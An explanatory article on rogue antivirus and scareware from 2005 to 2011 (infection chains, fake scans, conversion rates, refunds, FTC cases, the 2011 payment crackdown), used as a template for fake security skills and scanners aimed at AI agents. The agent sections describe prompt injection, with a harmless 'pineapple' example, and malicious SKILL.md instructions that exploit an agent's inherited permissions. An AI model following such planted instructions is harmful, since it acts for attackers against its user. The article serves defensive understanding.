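# Rogue antivirus and fake security tools as a template for attacks on AI agents

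## What is a fake security tool, and how does an AI agent get its tools?

A fake security tool is software that presents itself as protection but is malicious or protects nothing. *An Analysis of Rogue AV Campaigns*, by Cova, Leita and colleagues, dates such tools for personal computers back to at least 2005. By early 2026, the same disguise had appeared in software made for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, read files and install packages, often on its user's computer.

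The version aimed at people often starts with a pop-up. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission charged two companies in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, over pop-ups that imitated Microsoft Windows warnings. According to the FTC (2024), the pop-ups displayed a message that viruses had infected the computer and that the user should scan it "To avoid more damage". The scan typically listed serious problems regardless of the computer's condition, and the software to fix them cost between $27 and $58. Bitdefender, a maker of antivirus software, reported that investigators tried the scan on a computer they knew was free of viruses and got a list of problems each time. The companies settled for $26 million.

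A fake security tool aimed at AI agents looks like an ordinary entry in a catalog of add-ons. One example, SkillGuard, was offered as a lightweight malware scanner. The security company Snyk, which sells a competing scanner, reported in *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) that it caught SkillGuard trying to install a malicious program under the pretense of "updating definitions". Scanners that nobody has accused of wrongdoing are advertised in much the same way. The skills.sh listing for *claw-skill-guard*, for example, says the tool checks add-ons for malware and "install traps" before anyone installs them. A person or agent who reads only the sales pitches has little basis for telling the two scanners apart.

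### Four kinds of fake security tool

Fake security tools differ in what the victim is wrong about, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

When a useless product is sold by fear, the victim is wrong about the danger. The viruses shown on the screen don't exist, and the product sold to remove them does little or nothing. The harm to the buyer is mostly financial. The Restoro software, as the FTC described it, fits this category, as does most rogue antivirus, meaning fake security tools for personal computers that report invented infections and charge to remove them. Scareware is a broader term for any software or web page that uses false alarms to make someone install or pay for something.

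Malware disguised as a security tool can be free, because its operators make their money in other ways. The victim is misled about what the program does. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes an Android app called TrustBastion, which promised to detect scam messages, phishing and malware. The app contained nothing obviously dangerous. Once installed, it displayed an update prompt styled like one from Google, but the update was a program for spying on the phone and controlling it. This second program posed as a "Phone Security" feature and walked the user through switching on Android's Accessibility Services. These permissions are meant to help people with disabilities, and they let an app see and operate what is on the screen. The program's operators could then record the screen and display fake login pages for payment services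 such as Alipay and WeChat.

A fake tool that copies a real security brand relies on victims being mistaken about who made it. Malwarebytes' *Bogus Avast website fakes virus scan, installs Venom Stealer instead* (2026) describes a site with the logo and layout of the antivirus maker Avast. Visitors saw a short animation of a scan and a message that three threats had been found and removed, followed by a download that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. This works on people who trust Avast, perhaps for good reasons. Experts are targets too. Bukhteyev's *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS* (2026) reports lookalike download sites for Ghidra and dnSpy, programs that security researchers use to take software apart.

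The remaining kind is a genuine security tool whose release channel attackers have taken over. The victim knows who made the tool and what it is, but not that this release is malicious. The tool counts as fake only while the malicious release is the one people get. Trivy, for example, is an open-source scanner that looks for known weaknesses in software. On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it. They also tampered with a companion component that runs Trivy automatically whenever developers build their software, redirecting nearly all of its version labels to their own code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the altered component stole passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

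Real cases mix these kinds. The Avast imitation combined a false alarm, a borrowed brand and password-stealing malware. Symantec noted in 2009 that rogue products under invented names often used the same fonts, colors and layouts as trusted vendors. Cova and colleagues' definition of rogue security software also covers two kinds: programs that give little or no protection, and those among them that install the malware they are supposed to stop. A workable rule is to classify a mixed case by the mistake without which the trick would have failed. For the Avast site, the mistake was probably about the brand.

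### Why protection makes a good disguise

Security software asks for more access than almost anything else on a computer, and for sound reasons. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), written after a faulty driver from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world, explains why so many security products run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There, a product can monitor the whole system, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do, and resist being switched off even by someone with administrator rights. Malware would benefit from much the same abilities. Users would be suspicious of a flashlight app that asked to watch every file, but they expect an antivirus program to do so. TrustBastion's operators relied on this expectation when they presented the request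 for Accessibility access as a security step.

Users also can't see a security tool's work directly. They would notice within a minute if a word processor did nothing, but an antivirus program that does nothing looks just like one that has found nothing. Users see only a report on the work, such as a progress bar or a list of threats, and reports are easy to fake. The Avast imitation even scrolled a log that named a specific piece of malware.

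The buyer also can't easily check the result. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, described Secustick, a USB memory stick that was supposed to erase itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at the website Tweakers.net found that it had no self-destruct feature and didn't encrypt the data. Schneier, a professional cryptographer, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick on his own desk was any better. He compared this market to the used-car market in a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them, the average falls, and the process repeats until mostly bad cars ("lemons") are left. Buyers of security products fall back on reputation, reviews and recommendations, all of which Schneier considered mediocre signals.

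One of his readers, John Neystadt, objected in a comment on the essay that a used-car seller makes a single sale, while a software company needs its customers to come back for the next version and so has to protect its reputation. That is a fair point about companies that intend to keep their name, but it applies much less to people who don't. Symantec found makers of rogue products reissuing them under new names, and when the files behind TrustBastion went offline, the same code soon reappeared as an app called Premium Club.

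Even a warning from another security product may not prove that a tool is fake, because genuine scanners can look malicious. When Snyk tested Skill Defender, a legitimate scanner for agents, the scanner rated itself dangerous because its own files contained the suspicious patterns it searches for. Someone selling a fake scanner can give the same explanation when another product flags it.

Finally, a security tool can tell its user to switch off other defenses without seeming odd. According to Microsoft, Windows 10 and 11 generally disable their built-in antivirus automatically when another company's product takes over as the main one, while on Windows Server 2016 a rival product may have required the administrator to disable or uninstall it. Because such arrangements are ordinary, many people have already been told by a legitimate product to turn off their current protection first.

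### How an agent works with tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers put a program around the model, often called the runtime. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The runtime carries out the request and adds the result to the text, called the context. The model then reads the whole context again and chooses the next step. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished. The context contains all the model's information about the current task.

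A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agents load skills only when needed, so their context isn't filled with instructions that are irrelevant most of the time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025, and the format is now an open standard that several dozen agent products use.

A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the format's official document, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. This file opens with a header that must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description, of up to 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header, in ordinary language and with no restrictions on format. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run and other documents for it to read.

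Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) follows a skill for PDF files through its stages:

1. When the agent starts, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request.
2. A user asks for help with a PDF. The model judges from the description that the PDF skill is relevant and reads the whole of SKILL.md into its context.
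3. SKILL.md mentions a second file about filling in forms. The model opens that file only if the task involves a form. It can also run a bundled script that lists the form's fields.

The agent can run the script without reading it, in which case only the output, a list of form fields, enters the model's context, not the code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user relies on a skill's description when deciding whether to install it, and the agent relies on the same description when deciding whether to load it. The skill's author writes the description, and the format includes no check that the instructions below it match.

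A registry is a public catalog where people and agents can find and install skills, servers or packages. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) compares registries to app stores. A registry shows names, descriptions, download counts and sometimes malware scan results, and both people and agents can search it. In May 2026, ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, held about 64,000 skills, and another registry, LobeHub, gave access to about 288,000.

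Installing a skill can take a single command. According to its listing, ClawHub's *skill-guard*, a scanner skill that is not known to be malicious, is meant to replace that command with its own script, which downloads each new skill to a holding area, scans it, and installs it only if the scan comes back clean. This design is sensible for a legitimate scanner, but it would let a malicious one control what else the agent could install.

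Agents also get tools from MCP servers, which are programs that connect to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that dates from November 2024. Unlike a skill, which gives the agent text to follow, an MCP server gives it functions to call, each with a description and a defined set of inputs. A calendar server might offer a "create event" function that takes a title and a time. Li and colleagues write that users typically install these servers directly from developers' source code repositories and that no one has to review a server first. Once a server is connected, the runtime can request a list of its tools and pass it to the model. Some servers run on the user's computer with the same access to files as the user.

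### Whose permissions a skill runs with

An installed skill generally has the same permissions as the agent that uses it. Snyk explains that a skill on OpenClaw inherits the agent's ability to run commands, read and write files, and use the passwords and keys stored in the agent's environment.

Li and colleagues describe the resulting gap with two sets. Let *A* be everything the agent can do, including file operations, network calls and starting other programs. Let *D* be the part of *A* declared in the skill's description and a few optional header fields. When installing the skill, the user sees *D* and anything else they choose to read in the folder, but the skill's instructions can direct the agent to do anything in *A*. The user therefore grants the authority in *A* minus *D* without having seen it described. The approval also carries over to later sessions and applies to the skill's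 identity rather than to a particular version, so the author can later rewrite the instructions without needing new approval.

The size of *A* depends on the runtime. The same skill runs inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what software can reach) when a developer uses it through Anthropic's programming interface, but it can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers optional isolation. A header field lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but the standard doesn't require runtimes to enforce the list, and some ignore it.

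A fake antivirus program on Windows or Android has to persuade its victim to grant unusual access, but a malicious skill may already have that access once it is installed, whatever it claims to do. Posing as a security scanner therefore probably helps an attacker more after installation, because it provides a pretext for the skill to read private files, inspect other skills or download "updates".

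### Prompt injection

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page with a soup recipe. Near the bottom, the page's author has written that any AI assistant reading the page should end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the agent does so, it has followed an instruction that came from the page's author and not from the user. This is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that causes the agent to act for someone other than its user. In an attack, the planted text would ask for something harmful.

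It works because the request and the recipe reach the model as parts of the same text. Li and colleagues contrast this with a similar problem in databases. A program that pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command risks having the database execute part of that input. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the input through separate channels, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation, though MCP servers keep some of it because the model fills in defined inputs for a defined function.

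Every sentence in a SKILL.md file is an instruction, and the agent opens the file to follow it. A malicious instruction is therefore harder to notice there than a sentence about pineapple in a soup recipe, which a careful model might catch. The file's text enters the context with the same standing as the system prompt, and nothing marks it as coming from a stranger. If it conflicts with the user's request, the outcome varies by model and runtime.

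## How did fake antivirus persuade people to install and pay?

Most of the detailed evidence on rogue antivirus comes from 2008 to 2011, when researchers infected test computers with it, bought it, and obtained records from the servers behind it. Antivirus XP 2008, a Windows program also sold under names such as Malware Protector 2008, is a good example. Two investigations together cover the steps from infection to payment. In *Your PC is infected*, Szappanos (2009) traced an infection in which a desktop warning linked to a site named after Antivirus XP 2008, but the product that arrived was called VirusRemover2008. In *Rogue Antivirus Dissected*, Stewart (2008) paid for Antivirus XP 2008 and recorded what he got. The two products behaved alike, but it isn't certain that the same people made them.

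### One infection, step by step

The infection Szappanos traced began with a spam email that advertised pornography. Its link opened a page with an error message about a missing codec, software that lets a computer play a particular video format. People sometimes needed a new codec to watch a video, so the request was plausible. Clicking "Continue" downloaded an unrelated program.

That program downloaded others without the victim seeing. One was a variant of Srizbi, which added the computer to one of the world's largest botnets (networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Another showed a taskbar bubble warning that the system was infected. Clicking the bubble downloaded the next component.

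The malware then replaced the desktop background with a large malware alert. Because some people could ignore the wallpaper, it also set a screensaver that imitated the blue Windows crash screen, followed by a restart. Support staff at VirusBuster, the Hungarian antivirus company where Szappanos worked, took numerous calls from customers who mistook the screensaver for an endless cycle of crashing and rebooting.

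Meanwhile the malware disabled tools that might have removed it. A hidden component shut down a long list of security programs and kept restoring the malware's own startup entries. A script deleted the computer's restore points, the saved states that the owner could have returned it to. *Symantec Report on Rogue Security Software* (Fossi, Turner and colleagues, 2009) describes other rogue products that blocked the websites of real security companies. One of them, AVSystemCare, also blocked adware sites, possibly to keep out the competition.

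Victims who gave in and downloaded the recommended product got a scan that listed a handful of spyware programs and trojans. The list must have been made up, because Szappanos got a similar one on a freshly installed copy of Windows XP with no internet connection.

### What the buyer got

Stewart's copy of Antivirus XP 2008 reported 309 threats on a brand-new installation of Windows. Its registration tab led to a web page with a credit card form and a listed price of $49.95. The sellers charged his card $39.95 instead, and he received a registration code by email.

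Once he had activated the program, it showed all 309 threats as removed, and the urgent taskbar warnings went away. Some settings that had been greyed out, including the one that stopped the program from starting with Windows, now worked. After he unticked them, the pop-ups and the fake crash screen stopped, the warning vanished from the wallpaper, and he could change his desktop background again. The buyer therefore got relief from a nuisance that the seller had caused. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) describes the same effect in three later operations. The license key silenced the false alerts, which left customers feeling that the purchase had been worthwhile.

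The program did contain some working code. Its interface suggested that it recognized 102,563 viruses, but the definitions file that came with it covered 17 threats. Stewart noticed that many of these were older versions of the program itself. He tested the program with a file that contained only the word "test" but had a filename associated with malware. The "Realtime Protection" feature let the file through, but a manual scan found and removed it, evidently based on the name alone. Stewart thought this small amount of working code gave the makers plausible deniability. In court they could have called the program a weak antivirus product and the 309 threats false positives, which genuine products also produce.

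### How people reached the fake scan

Fossi and colleagues name four botnets that sent spam for Antivirus XP 2008 during 2008, but the program also spread in other ways. According to Sophos' *Rogue Antivirus Part 2*, its distributors, who worked on commission, could choose from several kinds of installer: a fake codec, a browser component, or a standalone program that someone with a botnet could install on computers without the users' consent. The installer first checked each computer's keyboard settings and quit if it found Russian, Ukrainian or one of several other languages of the region. Distributors could also send visitors to a fake online scanner to persuade them to install the program.

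Many of these visitors came from search engines. Scammers built pages around whatever people were suddenly looking for. DShield's *Why is Rogue/Fake AV so successful?* recounts that within a couple of hours of the actor Patrick Swayze's death in 2009, they had filled search results with pages that led to rogue antivirus. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, the scammers' server detected the programs that search engines use to index the web and gave them a page full of popular phrases, which earned a high ranking. It sent people who clicked on the result through a series of redirects to the fake scan. Scammers also exploited real security scares. After the Downadup worm infected well over a million computers in late 2008, they filled pages with phrases such as "remove virus" and "free anti-virus" that people would search for when they were already worried and looking for a remedy.

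Advertisements reached people who weren't looking for anything. Fossi and colleagues describe one company whose banner ads drew complaints, after which the advertising network stopped accepting any ads for security products. The company then made ads for legitimate businesses and a charity, and showed these only to computers at the network's own internet addresses, so staff checking the campaign from work would have seen nothing wrong. Everyone else saw an ad that ran a fake scan.

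By 2009, fake scan pages imitated a Windows XP window, with a moving bar labeled "System scan progress" and then a Windows-style alert listing the malware supposedly found. The scan was only an animation, since an ordinary web page can't search a visitor's disk for viruses. Some pages detected the visitor's version of Windows and changed their appearance to match. Clicking a button to remove the threats downloaded the rogue program, which repeated the false warnings and asked for payment.

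Scammers could often install their software without persuading the user, but they mostly sought the user's cooperation. Symantec received reports of 43 million attempted installations of more than 250 rogue programs between July 2008 and June 2009. For the 50 most reported programs, 93% of attempts involved a download that the user made on purpose, and 76% involved one that the user didn't know about or took for something else, such as a codec. The categories overlap because many scams used both. Fossi and colleagues suggest that scammers preferred cooperation for two reasons. People distrust programs that appear on their own, and where installing software without consent is illegal, a user who clicked "download" and accepted a license agreement gave the seller some legal protection.

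### What the 2010 studies measured

In *The Nocebo Effect on the Web*, Rajab, Ballard and other Google engineers studied how fake antivirus spread by re-examining 240 million web pages that the company's malware detection system had analyzed between January 2009 and January 2010. The system opened suspicious pages on a simulated Windows computer that lacked security updates, then looked for changes to the computer, unusual network traffic and files that commercial antivirus engines flagged. A separate algorithm looked for tricks aimed at the user, including fake antivirus.

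Google engineers found 11,480 domains (website names) that distributed fake antivirus. Over 13 months, fake antivirus rose from 3% to 15% of all the malware Google detected. The engineers applied the same February 2010 detection software to the whole period, so improved detection probably doesn't explain the rise. Google kept the detection algorithm secret, so outsiders can't check what it counted. Of the malicious domains that turned up in searches for fast-rising terms, 61% distributed fake antivirus.

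The median lifetime of the domains also fell, from less than ten hours in September 2009 to less than one hour in January 2010, probably because operators abandoned each domain as soon as Google listed it as dangerous. The study counted domains, so it can't show how many people saw a fake scan or believed it.

Cova and colleagues could observe victims more directly because the scammers had mistakenly left some server status pages public. The researchers had collected about 6,500 rogue antivirus domains in the summer of 2009 and used shared registration emails, server addresses and naming patterns to sort most of them into 127 likely campaigns. One campaign had registered about 750 domains with random five-character names on only eight dates. Thirty of the servers had such a status page, and on six of them it also showed which internet address was requesting which file. The researchers sampled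 these six servers continuously for 44 days and saw 372,096 addresses interact with rogue antivirus sites.

The requests followed a regular order, from scan to purchase or download and then to checks for updates, so the researchers could count how many visitors reached each step. Of roughly 332,000 internet addresses that loaded a scan, 25,447 (7.7%) downloaded the software the same day. The study estimated that the conversion rate from scan to payment was 1.36%. (A conversion rate is the share of people who encounter or install a fake product and then pay for it.) This is a best case, because the researchers could see requests for a payment page but not whether any money changed hands. They offered 0.26%, a rate borrowed from research on email spam, as a more cautious alternative. The counts are also of internet addresses rather than people, who can share an address or use several.

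Stone-Gross and colleagues had better data on payment because they had the sellers' own records. Hosting companies shut down the servers of three rogue antivirus businesses and gave the researchers access to what was stored on them. The three businesses' records show about 106 million installations, and in each business between 2.1% and 2.3% of installations led to a sale. (For one business the paper prints 2.4%, but its own counts work out at about 2.25%.)

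These rates start from an installed program, while the 1.36% starts from a web page, so they aren't directly comparable. But if 7.7% of the people who saw a scan downloaded the software, and about 2.2% of installations led to a sale despite constant alarms on the computer, then about 0.17% of the people who saw a scan paid. That is much nearer the cautious figure than the best case. The calculation is rough, because the sellers' records include installations forced onto computers whose owners had clicked on nothing, and some sites asked for payment before the download. Still, it suggests that 1.36% is too high.

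### Why people clicked

People who responded to fake alarms were doing something they had heard was sensible. Google (2010) attributed the success of fake antivirus to users' fear that their computers were vulnerable and "their desire to take the proper corrective action". Rajab and colleagues point out that users were usually advised to install protection against malware, and that Windows displayed prominent warnings when it was missing. Antivirus 2009 copied this warning by opening an imitation of the Windows Security Center that listed virus protection as "not found", even on a computer with a working antivirus program.

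Rogue antivirus borrowed much of its authority from real companies. Antivirus 2009 added a "security tip" with the search company's logo to search results, urging the user to activate the program. Some rogue products also had names similar to real ones. Many of VirusBuster's customers confused its product with a rogue program named VirusBurst, and the company had to explain repeatedly that it wasn't demanding money. In 2010 Bitdefender found a rogue product called Bytedefender on sites with addresses and layouts resembling its own.

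The people who raised the alarm also sold the remedy, and victims had no easy way of noticing this. For example, a malicious program called Zlob installed IE Defender on people's computers. IE Defender then correctly detected Zlob and prompted victims to pay for its removal. So a fake security tool doesn't always need an invented threat. The victims' mistake was to assume that the program reporting the infection had nothing to do with it. An independent scanner would have exposed the arrangement, but rogue software often shut down real scanners and blocked their makers' websites.

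Fear may have mattered less than the word "scareware" implies, at least for the first click. In 2008, psychologists at North Carolina State University showed 42 undergraduates three fake popup messages and one genuine Windows error while they did tasks on the web, according to SC Magazine. NC State's *New Study Highlights Risk of Fake Popup Warnings for Internet Users* reports that the students clicked "OK" on the fake messages 63% of the time, although the researchers had told them that some of what they saw would be false.

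Dark Reading's *Phony Pop-Up Warning Messages Dupe Most Users* lists the students' reasons for clicking, which had little to do with viruses. More than 40% said they wanted to get rid of the box, 23% said they always click "OK" on error messages, and about 12% said they clicked because the text told them to. The study was small, and students may be careless with a computer that isn't theirs, but their answers fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. Rogue antivirus made itself unbearable and then charged people to make it stop. Even someone who doubts a warning may click on it just to make it go away.

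Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research*, describes an experiment at Brigham Young University whose participants said they cared about security but routinely ignored genuine warnings, in part because they had grown used to seeing them. The same habit probably also leads people to obey fake warnings. A genuine warning is often meant to make people stop what they are doing, and a habitual click dismisses it. On a fake warning, that click starts the download. Michael Wogalter, one of the North Carolina psychologists, advised people to close such boxes instead of clicking "OK". However, Fossi and colleagues found rogue pop-ups that downloaded malicious code whichever button the user chose, including the X in the corner.

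A false virus alert usually arrives while its target is busy with something else, which can also make it more persuasive. Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, asked 87 students to memorize strings of nine letters and numbers, and interrupted some of the trials with urgent messages about computer updates. Some messages looked genuine, some imitated a known source but contained errors, and some named no source. Afterwards the students judged the same messages again without the memory task. They were more likely to accept fraudulent messages during the memory task, though the effect depended on the content, and pressure in a message could outweigh visible signs that it was fake.

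Fake scans also used two kinds of appeal that worked in an experiment on genuine malware warnings, which David Modic and Ross Anderson reported on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog. People ignored a general statement that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to one that described specific malware for stealing their bank details. Appeals to authority had some effect, while social cues didn't seem to work. A fake scan used both specific detail and authority, by listing named trojans in a window that appeared to come from Microsoft.

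In *Perceived deception*, Ormond, Warkentin and colleagues (2016) showed people a scareware scenario online and analyzed 213 responses. Those who thought the message was deceptive were less willing to install the software. People were more likely to see deception if they distrusted the source or felt confident that they could spot a lie, though the researchers note that earlier studies found no strong link between such confidence and accuracy. Someone who is suspicious of every alert will refuse the fake antivirus but may also refuse a real update.

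No one in these experiments was asked to pay, so they are better evidence of why people click than of why they pay. Someone who has spent three days with a crashing computer and a warning across the desktop may well be frightened by the time they decide whether to pay.

### Scareware now

Fake virus alerts have changed less than what follows them. The 2026 imitation of Avast's website, described earlier, used the same kind of animated scan that Google's engineers recorded in 2009. But its operators stole from visitors directly instead of asking them to pay, which removed the step at which most earlier victims dropped out.

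Kaspersky's *Scareware* describes a later version of the fake crash screen for phones. A flickering window makes the display appear damaged, though the text on it is perfectly readable, and offers to sell the user an antivirus product as the repair. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, recommends installing a genuine product from a reputable developer and always heeding its notifications. That advice is reasonable, but following it also trains people to act on security alerts, including fake ones.

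Some attackers now get victims to install malware by hand. In a trick called ClickFix, which spread widely in 2024 and 2025, a web page shows a fake error or a fake test that the visitor is human, with instructions to solve the problem by pasting a command into Windows. The command downloads malware. As with the missing codec of 2008, the attackers invent a small obstacle and supply the way around it, and a person who wants to get on with something else may not check what the command does.

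A list of bad addresses is of limited use against sites that last less than an hour, so browser makers have responded by examining the page itself. In 2025 Microsoft added a scareware blocker to its Edge browser, which uses a machine-learning model on the user's computer to recognize full-screen scam pages by their appearance. When it detects one, it exits full-screen mode, stops the sound and lets the user decide whether to continue. Because it works only inside the browser, it can't stop fake warnings from a program already on the computer, such as the wallpaper and the crash screen used in 2008.

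## What made fake antivirus profitable, and what cut it back?

Fake antivirus was profitable because installations were cheap and about one in 46 led to a sale. But the sellers had to collect their money through the ordinary credit card system, which gave banks and card companies a way to stop them.

### From installation to income

The most detailed accounts come from three businesses whose server records Stone-Gross and colleagues examined. The researchers called them AV1, AV2 and AV3 to protect police investigations. The three businesses took in about $133 million between March 2008 and August 2010. The table also shows chargebacks, payments that a buyer's bank reverses after a complaint.

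| | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan–Apr 2010 (about 3 months) | Jan 2009–May 2010 | Mar 2008–Aug 2010 |
| Installations | 8,403,008 | 6,624,508 | 91,305,640 |
| Sales | 189,342 | 137,219 | 1,969,953 |
| Income | $11.3 million | $5.0 million | $116.9 million |
| Refunds (share of sales) | 5,669 (3.0%) | 11,681 (8.5%) | 151,553 (7.7%) |
| Chargebacks (share of sales) | 1,544 (0.8%) | 3,024 (2.2%) | 30,743 (1.6%) |

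AV1 sold licenses for six months at $49.95, one year at $59.95 and two years at $69.95. Buyers chose the three in nearly equal numbers, so the average price was about $59.70. At that price, 189,342 sales come to $11.3 million, which matches the recorded income. Installations brought in an average of about $1.35 each, although about 98% brought in nothing. Refunds and chargebacks came to only $441,000.

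At list prices, the same multiplication gives about $8.6 million for AV2 and $164 million for AV3. Both totals are well above the reported income, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Discounts may account for some of it, since Stewart paid $10 less than the list price for Antivirus XP 2008. The AV1 figures are the most reliable of the three.

Most of AV1's income probably went to its affiliates, the distributors who got the software onto people's computers for a commission. Commissions in the trade ranged from 30% to 80% of a sale. AV1 paid 44 affiliates over about two months, at an average of roughly $60,000 a month each, and the most successful one made more than $1.8 million. These payments total about $5.3 million, or about 70% of what AV1 took in during two average months. If affiliates received the same share throughout, the owners kept around $3 million after refunds, before paying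 for servers and card processing.

Affiliates' costs could be very low. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that an affiliate could pay a botnet operator or similar supplier about $75 to put the program on 1,000 computers, and earned $25 to $35 for each sale (Krebs on Security, 2011). If one computer owner in 50 paid, the affiliate would get at least $500 back. Krebs credited the one-in-50 rate to the researcher Damon McCoy, but McCoy replied in a comment that it came from Stone-Gross and colleagues' paper and the scammers' own recruitment ads, and that it might not hold for installations bought in bulk. Even so, three sales per 1,000 computers would have covered the $75.

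How affiliates were paid also affected what else they did to a computer, a difference that FBI agent Stephen Oakes describes in Bradbury's *Follow the Money*. Affiliates paid a share of each sale needed the computer to keep working until its owner paid. Those paid per installation had no such concern, and could load the same computer with spyware and other malware for additional fees.

### Why the sellers gave refunds

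All three businesses refunded some of the customers who asked, to limit chargebacks, in which a buyer complains to their bank and the bank reverses the card payment. In a card sale, the seller sends the buyer's card details to a payment processor, which passes them through a card network such as Visa to the buyer's bank. If the bank reverses the charge, the processor recovers the money from the seller, or takes the loss if the seller has disappeared. Processors therefore have a reason to drop sellers with many chargebacks, and so do card networks.

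AV3 learned this in March 2009, when its main processor froze its account for about a month because of chargebacks. Afterwards AV3 gave more refunds and its chargebacks fell. This made financial sense because a month without card payments could cost AV3 as much as ten months of refunds. It took in about $4 million in an average month and refunded less than $400,000.

Stone-Gross and colleagues put the behavior into a simple model. An honest company refunds a steady share, *α*, of the requests it gets:

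refunds = *α* × requests

A fraudulent company starts refunding an additional share, *β*, when its accumulated chargebacks get close to the limit:

refunds = *α* × requests + *β* × requests × *N*

Here *N* is 1 near the limit and 0 otherwise. The researchers couldn't see the limits or the number of requests, so they tested a looser prediction, that refunds would rise with chargebacks even when sales stayed the same. They found that for every 100 additional chargebacks in a day, AV1 gave about 64 more refunds, AV2 about 123 and AV3 about 72. A wave of angry customers could have raised both numbers, though, and the researchers had no figures from honest companies for comparison. The frozen account is better evidence that the sellers were reacting to the threat of being cut off.

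Each business also ran a help desk to discourage complaints. When buyers had recognized the scam, staff typically told them how to remove the program but warned that their computer was still infected. They also claimed that genuine antivirus companies were slandering the product. According to Bradbury, one seller spent $6,000 to $7,000 a month on this support. Fewer than 10% of buyers asked for their money back. Virus Bulletin's *International co-operation leads to scareware arrests* (2011) suggests a simpler explanation, that many victims may never have realized they had been cheated because the alarms stopped once they paid.

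Changing the product's name helped too, because complaints usually appeared on consumer forums within three to seven days, and anyone who searched for the name would find them. AV2, which had server problems and kept the same names for longer, had the highest rates of refunds and chargebacks.

Some processors helped the sellers avoid the limits by letting them open several accounts and switch between them every 30 to 45 days, so that no single account collected too many complaints. Processors could charge risky customers nearly 15% of each transaction. All three businesses used ChronoPay, a processor run by Russian businessmen that also handled payments for UNICEF, Greenpeace and the antivirus maker Kaspersky. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought this legitimate business made card companies reluctant to drop ChronoPay.

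### The Innovative Marketing case

Lawsuits were slow by comparison. In 2008 the FTC sued seven defendants in its case against Innovative Marketing. The company's products included WinFixer, DriveCleaner and XP Antivirus, according to TNW's *FTC wins $163 million from woman who tricked 1 million users* (2012). The FTC charged that the defendants had deceived more than a million people with advertisements that ran a fake scan and then offered software for $40 to $60.

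A federal court ordered the scheme to stop while the case went on. In 2011 one defendant, Marc D'Souza, and his father agreed to give up $8.2 million. Two others also settled, and the FTC won default judgments against three more. In 2012 the court ordered the last defendant, Kristy Ross, to pay more than $163 million and banned her from selling security software. Ross appealed, arguing in part that she wasn't personally liable for what the company had done. The FTC reported in 2014 that the appeals court had rejected this argument because accepting it could have left the agency with an order against an empty company.

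The case established that individuals could be held responsible for scareware, but the trade didn't visibly shrink while the case was going on. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that Microsoft's security products removed fake antivirus from 5.3 million computers in the first half of 2009 and 7.8 million in the second.

### Mac Defender

In May 2011 the scam reached large numbers of Apple users. Mac Defender, also called Mac Security and Mac Protector, spread through manipulated Google image results that sent people to a false virus warning. Early versions needed the user's password to install, but later ones didn't. MacRumors' *Apple Investigating 'MACDefender' Malware, Support Staff Barred From Assisting Customers* (2011) quotes an Apple support worker as saying that more than half of a week's calls were about Mac Defender. Apple's policy at the time barred support staff from helping customers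 remove malware, though some quietly helped anyway.

Apple then published removal instructions and, on May 31, a security update. According to CISA's *Apple Releases Malware Detection Tool* (2011), the update removed any copies of Mac Defender it found and enabled File Quarantine, the Mac feature that checks downloads, to recognize the program. Macs would also fetch a new list of known malware every day. TidBITS (2011) reported that a new version of Mac Defender appeared soon after the update. Daily updates shortened how long a new version could spread unrecognized, but the makers could keep producing new ones.

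Krebs on Security (2011) found that two websites connected with the Mac scams, one of which took payments, were registered with the same email address. Leaked company documents linked that address to ChronoPay's financial controller. ChronoPay denied any involvement. In late June, Russian police arrested its co-founder, Pavel Vrublevsky, on suspicion of hiring a hacker to attack a competitor. A source involved in the later search of ChronoPay's offices told Krebs that police found evidence that employees ran customer support for Mac Defender and other fake antivirus programs.

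Chester Wisniewski, a security adviser at Sophos, told Bradbury that all the Mac fake antivirus activity vanished the day after the arrest and never returned. Apple's update had been available for about three weeks by then. The timing suggests that the arrest ended the campaign, but ChronoPay seems to have provided both the payment service and the customer support, so the timing doesn't show whether losing the payment service or losing the support mattered more.

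### Why the trade shrank in 2011

Windows users also saw much less fake antivirus that summer. Krebs on Security's *Huge Decline in Fake AV Following Credit Card Processing Shakeup* (2011) reported that the number of McAfee customers encountering it had fallen by more than 60% since late May. According to CIO, Kaspersky counted 50,000 to 60,000 attacks a day in June and fewer than 10,000 later.

Blocked payments have the most direct evidence. On July 2, BestAV, one of the larger distribution networks, told its affiliates that it couldn't pay them in full because of "significant sums of money hanging in the banks, or in processing". Several other networks closed or warned that payments might not come. Affiliates did most of the spreading, so they had little reason to continue if nobody paid them. This also explains how trouble at a few payment processors could affect infections on millions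 of computers within weeks.

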